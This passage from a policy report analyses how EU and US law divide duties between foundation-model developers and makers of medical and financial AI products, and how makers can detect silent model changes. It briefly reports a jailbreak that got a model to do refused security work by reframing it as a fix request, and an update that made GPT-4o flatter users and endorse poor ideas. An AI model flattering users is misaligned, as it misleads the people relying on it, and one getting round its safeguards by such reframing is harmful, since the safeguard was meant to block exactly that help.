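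Product A always has this split, because different companies made the model and the device. A national authority that needs the developer's technical documents can ask the AI Office to request them on its behalf. This route to the developer doesn't depend on the device maker's contract, though it may be slow.

The Commission has promised guidelines on how to apply Article 25. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025) that it would issue them separately from its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The draft classification guidelines came more than three months late, and Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on compliance was still to follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the Article 25 guidelines.

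### Principles for dividing duties

The Act gives most duties to the company that chooses the product's purpose. Other reasonable approaches would assign duties based on who controls the cause of a fault, who could have foreseen it, who profits from the product, who has the skill to correct the fault, or who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

These principles can point to different companies. For example, Product A might inherit a fault that makes it underrate heart attacks in patients who report only nausea and tiredness, and Product B might inherit one that makes it rank badly written hardship requests too low.

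| Principle | Product A's missed heart attacks | Product B's bias against bad writing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer, over the training; device maker, over how far ratings depend on the model | Developer, over the training; bank, over the decision to rank letters |
| Foreseeability | Mostly the device maker, which knows it will meet such patients | Bank, which knows who writes to it |
| Benefit | Both, though the device maker earns money from this particular use | Mostly the bank, which saves staff time |
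| Capability | Developer, to retrain the model; device maker, to judge the ratings | Developer, to retrain the model; bank, to decide what counts as urgent |
| Cheapest prevention | Depends on how many products share the fault | Bank |

For Product B, most of the principles favour making the bank responsible. It can test for the bias and, if necessary, stop using the rankings, which would cost far less than retraining a general model for one bank's letters.

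Product A is a harder case. Suppose the developer could fix the gap for €2 million, and each device maker could work around it for €50,000 by sending these patients to a nurse. Ten device makers would spend €500,000 in total on workarounds, so they should act, but if there were more than 40, retraining the model would be cheaper. No single device maker would pay the developer €2 million to save itself €50,000, though, and the makers may not know about each other. Without a legal duty or a way to share the cost, the developer might never retrain the model, even when that is the cheaper option overall.

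The comparison also depends on every device maker knowing about the gap. Finding it could take each of them months of testing, whereas the developer may already have a record of it. Even when device makers can correct a fault at the lowest cost, the developer may be able to warn them about it for less than they would spend finding it.

### Should developers have heavier duties?

The argument for heavier duties on developers is strongest for faults like Product A's, which begin in training and affect many products. A small device maker can't correct the training data and has little bargaining power to make the developer do it. Yet the Act would make that device maker responsible for the quality of data it has never seen. Developers also choose to sell their models for almost any purpose and earn money from medical and financial customers.

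The Act gives developers of the most powerful models extra duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, which the developer must assess and reduce. These are risks to the EU as a whole, so a model's tendency to underrate certain heart attacks would probably not qualify unless it had spread through a large part of the health system.

One argument against heavier duties for developers is that a developer with thousands of API customers may find it impossible to monitor what they all do, as Schnurr points out. It also cannot test its model for purposes it has never heard of. If the law made the developer responsible for every high-risk use, it might forbid such uses or charge all its customers for the extra risk. Article 25 already gives suppliers of AI systems a reason to forbid high-risk uses, because those that clearly do so have less duty to help.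 Product makers might also test less carefully if they could blame the developer.

These objections are much weaker for duties that don't depend on the final use. A developer can investigate a fault that several customers have reported, and correct it if it is widespread, without knowing how each hospital sorts its patients. I would divide duties on that basis if the costs are similar to those in the example, but nobody has published enough about the cost of such repairs to be sure.

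### The United States without a general AI law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, although some states have AI laws. Product A's maker is in a similar position in both places, because American device law also gives the main responsibility to the company that sells software for a medical purpose. The developer's position differs more, because no general federal law requires it to document its model for the device maker, and the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary.

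American regulators can adapt their demands to each industry without first settling what counts as a general-purpose model or a substantial modification. But they leave gaps between industries. The federal guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI, and no general law fills that gap. A developer that sells in Europe must already prepare documents for its European customers, so it could give American hospitals and banks much the same information at little extra cost. Whether they get it depends on their contracts and the developer's goodwill.

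## What the model developer must tell the product maker and the regulator

An information duty is a legal or contractual obligation to tell another company or a regulator specified facts about a model. EU law already puts some of these duties on model developers, and more will apply to regulated products from August 2028. The United States relies more on voluntary disclosure. The FDA is considering a voluntary filing for developers, and a federal rule requiring software companies to explain their predictive tools to hospitals ends on 28 December 2026.

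### Publishing, telling a customer and telling a regulator

Suppose the developer of Product A's model knows that the model sometimes mixes up speakers when three people talk, which can put a daughter's symptoms in her mother's record. The developer could publish this, tell the device maker privately, or file it with the regulator in confidence.

If the developer publishes information about the model, every device maker can read it, including those that rent the model through a cloud host and that the developer cannot identify. Hospitals and researchers can check it too. But competitors and attackers will also read it, so developers tend to publish general descriptions and hold back the details.

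A private disclosure can contain more because a non-disclosure agreement protects it. The device maker can use it immediately, for example by testing consultations with relatives in the room. But hospitals and other device makers learn nothing from it, and a developer may tell a large customer more than a small one.

A regulator can ask for the most sensitive records, compare products that share a model and refuse approval. But a device maker can't work around a fault that only the regulator knows about, and the public may never hear of it. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI vendors help decide in advance whether to approve treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in health care, reports that the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months without announcing them. The records became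 public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised the figure to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

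- the tasks the developer intends the model for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, licence and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to connect the model to other software
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it

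This list would help an engineer connect the model to Product A, but it contains little about how well the model works. It omits test results, known faults and the languages in which the model performs poorly. The device maker could argue that without these it cannot have a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. The developer could reply that a general description is enough, and no court has settled the point.

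Developers must also keep a longer set of documents that the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. These documents cover training methods, computing power, energy use and how the developer checked its data for bias. The AI Office can therefore get the information about bias checks, but Product A's maker has no express right to it, even though it has to answer for biased urgency ratings. The developer has to publish only a summary of its training content. It must also have a copyright policy, which is a separate requirement.

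The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a documentation form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Developers that sign this part of the Code also promise to answer further questions from those companies, normally within 14 days. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with Article 53, but their customers can't rely on the 14-day promise.

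The duty in Article 53 does not depend on a contract, so Product A's maker can ask the developer for the documentation even if its only agreement is with the cloud host.

### Extra duties for high-risk systems

Article 25 goes further, but only for high-risk systems. Its second paragraph applies when one company takes over as provider of another company's AI system, for example by giving a general assistant a medical purpose. The 2026 amendments spell out what the original provider must then do, where relevant. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it has to:

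- supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements
- tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes"
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The item on failure modes is probably the most valuable, because a supplier may already know about faults that would take its customer months to find. But a supplier that has never tested its system in Welsh can't report how it fails in Welsh, and the duty to report could even discourage it from testing.

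Product A's maker cannot use this list because it built its own system around a bare model, so there is no original system provider to ask. A reseller that turned a finished note-taking assistant into a tool for rating urgency could use the list, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk changes.

The device maker has to rely instead on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 25(4) has no list of minimum contents, so the parties could sign an agreement that omits failure modes. The device maker would benefit from copying the three items from Article 25(2)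 into its first draft.

### Trade secrets and open-source models

Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when an original provider helps a new one. It does not mention the written agreements in Article 25(4). For those, Schnurr refers to Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which suppliers should share information without compromising their trade secrets. Article 53(1)(b) separately protects secrets. None of these provisions settles what happens if the device maker cannot comply without seeing a trade secret.

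A developer can often disclose what the product maker and the regulator need without giving away confidential details. It can reveal that its model mixes up speakers without revealing how it trained the model, and it can say roughly how much of its medical training text was in German without handing over the text. Performance figures are harder to share. Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard them as sensitive because competitors could use them, although the device maker needs them to judge accuracy.

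The two open-source exceptions differ in whether they cover general-purpose models. Article 53 excuses developers of open-source models from the documentation for authorities and downstream companies if the weights and basic information about the model are public, unless the model poses systemic risks. Article 25(4) excuses suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement with the company they supply, but it doesn't excuse suppliers of general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source model could therefore need a written agreement with a medical software company without having to give it the standard documentation.

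This duty may be hard to enforce. If the device maker downloads the weights from a public website, the developer doesn't know the device exists and the two companies haven't negotiated anything. The duty is more realistic when the developer also sells hosting or technical support to the device maker.

### Direct or along the chain

Schnurr's June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, considers how information should reach the maker of a high-risk system. In a direct arrangement, every supplier deals with that maker. In a chain, each company collects information from its own suppliers and passes it to its customers.

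The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct arrangement, because it mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr prefers the chain, which uses existing contracts and needs fewer agreements. If 200 device makers each use the same five models through one cloud host, direct arrangements would take 1,000 agreements and a chain 205. A device maker may also be unable to identify every supplier, especially if its product is an AI agent that calls outside web services while it runs.

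Article 25(4) does not cover most of what suppliers further up the chain owe each other, so what they share depends on their contracts. If the cloud host has no right to the developer's failure reports, it has nothing to pass on. Even if it receives a report that the model mixes up speakers, it might not realise that any of its customers records medical consultations.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the high-risk provider concerning that system. This would keep a web search company from becoming a regulated medical supplier just because an agent once used its service. For Product A, however, the duty would fall on the cloud host and not on the developer, which knows far more about the model. A better rule would let the device maker go directly to the developer when the host can't answer, as Article 53 already does for basic documentation.

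Microsoft, one of the companies that gave support or input to Schnurr's series, has mixed interests. It hosts other companies' models, so a chain would give it more work, while narrower duties would help it as a supplier. The proposals that narrow the duty warrant more caution than the paper's list of useful information, which would be demanding for suppliers.

### What suppliers might share

The developer or host has to warn device makers about new faults, because a device maker can't ask about a fault it has never heard of. Other information depends on the product, so the device maker has to request it. If Product A misses a heart attack, for example, its maker will have questions that the developer could not have anticipated. Schnurr calls the first approach "push" and the second "pull", and recommends that agreements include both.

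He would also let suppliers refuse requests that the customer can't connect to a specific duty under the Act, since one with thousands of customers could otherwise get more questions than it can handle. The more a model affects the risks of the finished product, the more its customer should be able to ask. Product A's maker could ask a lot, because the model itself produces the urgency rating.

The paper proposes categories of information for several of the high-risk duties. The examples for Product A are invented.

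| Product maker's duty | What a supplier might share | Example for Product A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks found, tests done and safeguards added | Whether anyone tested for false reassurance |
| Data governance | Content, quality, gaps and bias checks for each dataset | How much medical text was in German |
| Accuracy and robustness | Average performance, how it varies and what makes it worse | Whether errors increase in hour-long consultations |
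| Monitoring after sale | New risks, weaknesses and corrections | A fault another customer found in summaries |
| Serious incidents | Incidents linked to the model, including in other products | A missed emergency at a clinic using a different assistant |
| Record-keeping | Logs that the supplier holds | What the host recorded during a disputed consultation |

These are proposals for discussion, and the Act does not list them. The gap is most serious for incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate them, but it places no equivalent duty to cooperate on others in the chain. If five device makers each see one strange missed emergency, each may assume it happened by chance. The developer could notice the pattern, but only if the device makers report their cases to it. Schnurr suggests the industry could set up a shared incident database, as aviation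 has done.

The supplier could disclose the most sensitive facts, such as security weaknesses or the sources of the training data, to a regulator or a trusted private reviewer instead of the customer. Contracts could probably provide for a private reviewer under present law. Telling a regulator instead would be a bigger change, because Article 25(4) is meant to help the customer comply.

### A request from Product A's maker

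If Product A's maker planned to sell in the EU, it might send the following request to the developer and cloud host. The middle column shows what the maker could get under Article 53 in December 2026, assuming the developer released the model after August 2025 and the model isn't open-source. The last column shows what the maker could demand through its written agreement once the high-risk duties apply to medical devices in August 2028.

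| Item requested | Secured now? | From August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Version, licence and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum length of a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Types and origins of training data | Yes, in general terms | Probably in more detail |
| Languages and patient groups with little training data | Not expressly | Probably |
| Known faults in summaries and urgency ratings | Partly, as limitations of the model | Probably |
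| Error rates by language and length of conversation | Not expressly | Probably, if the developer has them |
| Whether medical exam questions were in the training data | Not expressly | Arguable |
| Access to a fixed version for testing | No | If needed to comply |
| Logs from a disputed consultation | No | If needed to investigate |
| Similar faults reported by other customers | No | Arguable |

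The developer is more likely to agree to a request if the maker gives a reason for each item. For example, the maker could ask for error rates in conversations longer than 30 minutes, explaining that it has to declare Product A's accuracy and that many of the product's consultations last that long. That is much harder to refuse than a request for all the developer's test results.

Today the maker can be sure of getting very little information beyond the general facts in the first three rows. It can bargain for the rest, and it is already expected to control its suppliers under EU device law, but neither bargaining nor that law gives it a clear claim to information from a developer with which it has no contract.

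### The FDA's master file

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the idea of a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The agency already accepts master files from suppliers that want to give it confidential information without showing it to their customers. Under the new idea, a model developer or platform provider could file a description of its model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application with the filer's permission. Under the existing programme, the filer gives permission in a letter of authorisation, and FDA reviewers consult the file when they assess the device.

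Innolitics lists the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates among the information a developer could disclose. HLTH (2026), a health technology events company, adds training methods, known limitations, safety measures and evaluations specific to health care. This fuller list is more useful for judging Product A than the minimum list in Annex XII, which includes no medical tests.

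Applied Clinical Trials reported that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The same file might support both a note-taking tool and an insulin adviser, but a model's tendency to confuse similar numbers would be far more dangerous in the adviser.

A reviewer could still use the file to ask better questions. If the file showed that the model was trained on very little medical text in Spanish, the reviewer could ask Product A's maker for more tests with Spanish-speaking patients. The maker would not see the file but could guess a good deal about its contents from the request. If ten device makers used the model, the developer would also save effort by describing it once instead of ten times.

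The FDA worries that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Medical devices bring in only a small part of a general-purpose model developer's income, and a list of known faults could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Competition might help, because once one developer has filed, device makers have a reason to choose its model over others.

Master files for drug ingredients are the obvious precedent. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc gives the example of a gel capsule maker. The company may not want to share its ingredients or process with the drug company that buys its capsules, but the FDA needs this information to assess the drug.

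Drug master files are also voluntary, but a drug application is incomplete without information about the ingredients. A capsule maker that did not disclose what was in its capsules would therefore lose the sale. The FDA has no settled requirement for comparable information about foundation models, so a model developer that files nothing may not lose any sales.

Knowing the ingredients also helps a reviewer less with a model than with a drug. A chemist can predict fairly well how a capsule will dissolve from its ingredients, but no reviewer could use the architecture and data sources of Product A's model to predict how the product would rate chest pain. The known limitations and medical evaluations would therefore be the most valuable parts of the file, and the agency would need some way to check that they were complete.

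### The American rule on decision-support tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule gave American hospitals another source of information by requiring certified software to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool it offered. They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performed.

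The rule covered tools that learn from training or example data and produce outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that this definition does not depend on the level of risk. If a records company had built Product A's urgency rating into its certified software, the rule would very probably have applied, whether or not the FDA considered the rating a device.

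The rule put the duty on the records company. If the company rented a foundation model, it could pass on only what the developer had told it, but the rule at least gave it a reason to ask the developer for more.

ONC's HTI-5 rule removes the source attributes and the related duty to manage the tools' risks, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office. ONC went ahead with ending the AI disclosures although it dropped many of its other planned cuts. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14, a figure that *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) also reports.

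ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and anti-discrimination rules were the proper safeguards for algorithms. A large majority of the public comments on this point opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

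The commenters have the better argument. A hospital needs these facts mainly before it buys a tool, so low readership at the bedside proves little. Many of the decision-support tools in health records also get no FDA review. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract.

### How much developers publish

When the law requires little, buyers depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

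Scores varied widely around the average of 40. IBM scored 95, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives xAI and Midjourney 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that four companies that sell mainly to other businesses received about five times as many points on average as the other nine on "upstream" indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model. Four companies are a small sample, but their scores suggest that a developer can publish these facts and stay in business.

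A product maker should not choose a model by its total score on the index. The index measures public disclosure, and a developer with a low score may tell its customers more in private. The score also gives reporting energy use the same weight as describing a known risk. This edition includes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released newer models.

The individual indicators are more useful. xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. These are the most serious omissions for Product A's maker, because knowing the gaps in the data could help it decide which patients to test, and knowing the risks could help it decide which errors to look for. The bank behind Product B would also want to know what instructions the developer gave the people who rated answers during post-training,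 because those raters may have rewarded polished writing. All 13 companies published little about their models' effects on society and the environment. That information matters to the public but would not help either firm choose test cases.

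## When the model changes or disappears after approval

The developer of a rented model can change or remove it after the product has passed its tests. The options for the maker of Product A, the clinical assistant, then depend largely on how much warning the developer gives.

| Event | What the maker can do | Is it still the approved product? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer announces a new version | Compare the versions, then decide whether to move | Yes, until the maker moves; after that, only if the old evidence still holds |
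| The developer changes the model without notice and keeps the name | Nothing, until its own tests or its users reveal the change | Perhaps not, although the paperwork still matches |
| The developer retires a version | Test and adopt a replacement before the deadline | Only until the deadline |
| Access ends suddenly | Switch the product off or use a back-up model | No |

The most useful way to judge whether a product is still the same is to ask whether the tests that supported its approval would give the same results today. An update that leaves the urgency ratings alone does not create a new product, but a stricter filter that blocks consultations about overdoses does, even if the model's weights are unchanged. The model's name is a poor guide. Identical weights are a better one, but the developer can also change its filters, its own instructions to the model or the computers that run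 it.

Model retirement is the most predictable of these events, but it is awkward for long-lasting products. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, and the maker of Product C cannot expect to rent the same version of its voice assistant's model for that long. The maker can keep using the driving model because it holds the weights.

### How much behaviour shifts

The best-known measurement of such changes is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed more than its ability had declined, but a change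 in behavior is still a problem for a product maker whose software depends on the old behavior.

Later work found that models sold under the same name can differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 gave measurably different answers. This might happen, for example, when a host compresses the weights to save money.

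A fault in the developer's computers can have a similar effect. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers. The error affected about 0.8% of requests in early August 2025 and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic had not meant to change the model, and its tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

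Customers have also complained about deliberate changes. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly altered its programming tool, Claude Code, and that developers said the tool got worse. The company's Fable 5 model had safeguards that limited its help with building advanced AI models, and users weren't told when this happened. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. Hidden safeguards are a particular problem for product makers, who may mistake a deliberately limited answer for a weak one and waste weeks adjusting their instructions to the model.

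### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the rewards that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the differences to be subtle.

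If the same shift made Product A more likely to agree with doctors, its average accuracy might barely change, since doctors are usually right. The maker would need to test it on recordings in which the doctor says something wrong and look at those results separately.

OpenAI could reverse its mistake quickly because it still had the old version and ran ChatGPT itself. A product maker can return to the earlier version only if the developer still offers it.

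### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests that Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by citizenship.

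Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. Forrester cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who said the model refused to review some code for security problems but helped when asked to fix it. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It complied with the order but objected that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

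The government lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reported, and access returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour in question. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic warned that the classifier might also flag harmless requests during routine programming, Search Engine Journal reported.

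Product A would seldom trigger a filter aimed at computer code. The arrangement still matters for any approved product, because a request to one named model can now produce an answer from another. The maker should test both models in advance and record which one answered.

No hospital, bank or carmaker appears to have publicly documented harm from the suspension. Forrester thought substantial effects on businesses were unlikely because the models were so new that few businesses had built them into products. The case therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

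Forrester advises firms to test back-up models in advance, list every process that depends on one named model, and ask software suppliers which models their products contain. It argues against simply switching to a foreign developer, whose models carry their own export and political risks. It also notes that the law may forbid a developer from warning its customers.

A back-up model for a regulated product needs its own evidence, which could nearly double the cost of testing. The alternative may be to do without a model for a while. Nurses can sort Product A's patients if the hospital has kept enough trained staff.

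### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The simplest method is to rerun a fixed set of test cases on a schedule, as Product B's bank could with its old letters. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether running such a test every night would be enough to detect when a cloud supplier changed its model without notice.

How many runs the test needs depends on the size of the change. Suppose Product A makes dangerous errors in 1% of consultations and an update doubles the rate to 2%. If the maker already knows the old rate well, it needs roughly

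*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

independent runs, where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The answer is about 790. Errors come in whole numbers, which makes the formula slightly optimistic, so 1,000 runs is a safer choice. The maker would then expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, and has to decide how many should raise an alarm.

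| Alarm raised at | Chance of a false alarm in one test | Chance of noticing the doubled rate in one test | False alarms if the test runs weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors | 4.8% | 85% | Two or three a year |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 53% | About one in six years |

The stricter threshold would still catch the doubling within two weeks 78% of the time. For most hospitals, that is probably better than investigating several false alarms a year, unless each week's delay is very dangerous.

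Rarer errors require much larger tests, with about 8,000 runs needed to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the maker does not know the old error rate, it has to test both versions, which it can do only while the old one is still available. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 1,800 runs of each version.

The maker should compare results case by case, because comparing only totals can hide a change. If 10 recordings out of 1,000 failed last month and 10 different ones fail now, the error rate is the same even though different patients are at risk. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same recording, a single new error would prove that something had changed. But rented models usually vary a little between runs, so the maker should run the whole set of recordings several times before launch to learn how much variation is normal.

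A fixed test set can miss changes in situations it leaves out, so the maker should also compare samples of everyday output, which does not require knowing the right answers. The maker could take 500 summaries from before a suspected change and 500 from after it, and measure the difference in average length. It would then mix all 1,000 together, split them at random into two groups of 500, measure the difference again, and repeat this thousands of times. If the random splits almost never produce a difference as large as the original one, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference.

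The patients may have changed instead of the model. A flu outbreak could lengthen the summaries and raise the share of urgent ratings. If results on the fixed test set stay the same while everyday output shifts, a change in the patients is the more likely cause.

Some changes affect too small a share of requests for either method to catch. Schnurr describes how suppliers test new versions on a random selection of users. If 5% of Product A's requests went to a version with a 2% error rate, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.05%, and the maker would need about 250,000 runs to notice. The maker would do better to ask the developer to label every answer with the exact version that produced it.

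### Changes that the FDA agrees to in advance

American device makers can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the original product. They do this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them, according to Covington.

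Product A's maker might propose to adopt newer versions from the same developer if each passes a 1,000-case test and misses no more emergencies than the last. It could name a back-up model in the same plan. It is not settled whether the FDA would let a maker replace an entire foundation model this way.

The plan works much less well for a change the maker doesn't know about, because the maker has committed to testing changes before they take effect, and the developer has already made this one. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how makers should detect and respond to updates that a model's developer initiates, and mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering a range of requirements for changes, from a note in the maker's own quality records to prior FDA authorisation.

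Lenz identifies a related gap in the current quality rules. A design change triggers new checks, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change to trigger them. She suggests that the rules may need updating. A scheduled test would partly fill the gap because it would take place whether or not the design had changed.

A sensible rule would let product makers adopt model updates that pass tests the FDA has already agreed to, and send updates that fail or have not been tested back to the agency. Requiring FDA authorisation for every update would be hard to justify, because developers release new versions faster than the agency could review them, and a maker waiting for review might have to keep running an old version with a known fault. Relying only on makers' own records would let makers under commercial pressure decide for themselves which changes were minor.

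### When an update makes a new product in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr considers a supplier of recruitment software that replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, significantly changing the software's accuracy. Whether that change is substantial depends on what the original assessment anticipated. The Act makes a similar allowance for systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider set out the changes in advance and they stay within the limits it assessed.

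The Act borrows this idea from general EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide to that law treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and does not require a maker to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This saves a lot of work when a pump gets a new display. But when a product gets a new foundation model, the maker cannot tell from the design which aspects are unaffected, and has to rerun most of the tests to find out.

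Updating one product can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards. The second raises the alarm sooner for patients with high scores. The first system's maker then improves its scoring of elderly patients, under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may miss patients it would have caught before. Neither maker has broken the rule, and only the hospital can test the two systems together.

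Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU device authorities already have for medical software. He also points to draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on digital product security. The question in that guidance is whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Examples would help Product A's maker classify announced updates, but it would still have to discover silent ones first.

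### Short notice for British banks

Financial firms in Britain have raised the same problem with their regulators. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a consortium on AI whose members include large banks, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which come "often at short notice". They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, because one update can reach many firms at once.

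The minutes do not identify speakers or give figures, and members' views are not the regulators' policy. The minutes show that firms worry about short notice, but not how often it has caused harm.

According to the Bank of England, members at the June meeting noted that a single AI system often contains several models whose suppliers can update them separately, so firms should test both the parts and the whole. They also discussed errors that spread slowly across firms and become visible only when somebody compares the firms' results. A bank that checks 100 letters a week would expect one error at a 1% error rate and two at 2%, so it could not tell the two rates apart. Ten banks using the same model could get the 1,000 runs they need each week by pooling their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as an error.

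### Version pinning and missed fixes

Version pinning lets a customer keep using one fixed version of a model until the customer chooses to switch. It turns most unannounced changes into announced ones and gives the maker of Product A time to test a replacement. But pinning usually keeps only the weights constant, so it would not have protected customers from Anthropic's server faults in 2025. It also does not protect against retirement or a government order.

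The main drawback of pinning a model is that improvements arrive late. A pinned model keeps its known weaknesses, including any that attackers have learned to exploit. The developer can still deliver some fixes by adding a filter in front of the old weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a new filter can also block legitimate requests, so the product maker has to test it too.

Whether the maker should test the new version before switching depends on how dangerous the known flaw is compared with the unknown ones in the new version. Suppose Product A handles 10,000 consultations a week, and a flaw in the pinned version causes a dangerous error in one consultation in 10,000. Testing the new version takes six weeks, so about six errors would occur during the wait. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the new version has a fault that causes 20 extra errors a week and goes unnoticed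 for ten weeks. Switching immediately would then cause 20 errors on average, so the maker should test first. If the known flaw affected one consultation in 1,000, 60 errors would occur during the wait, and the maker should switch immediately.

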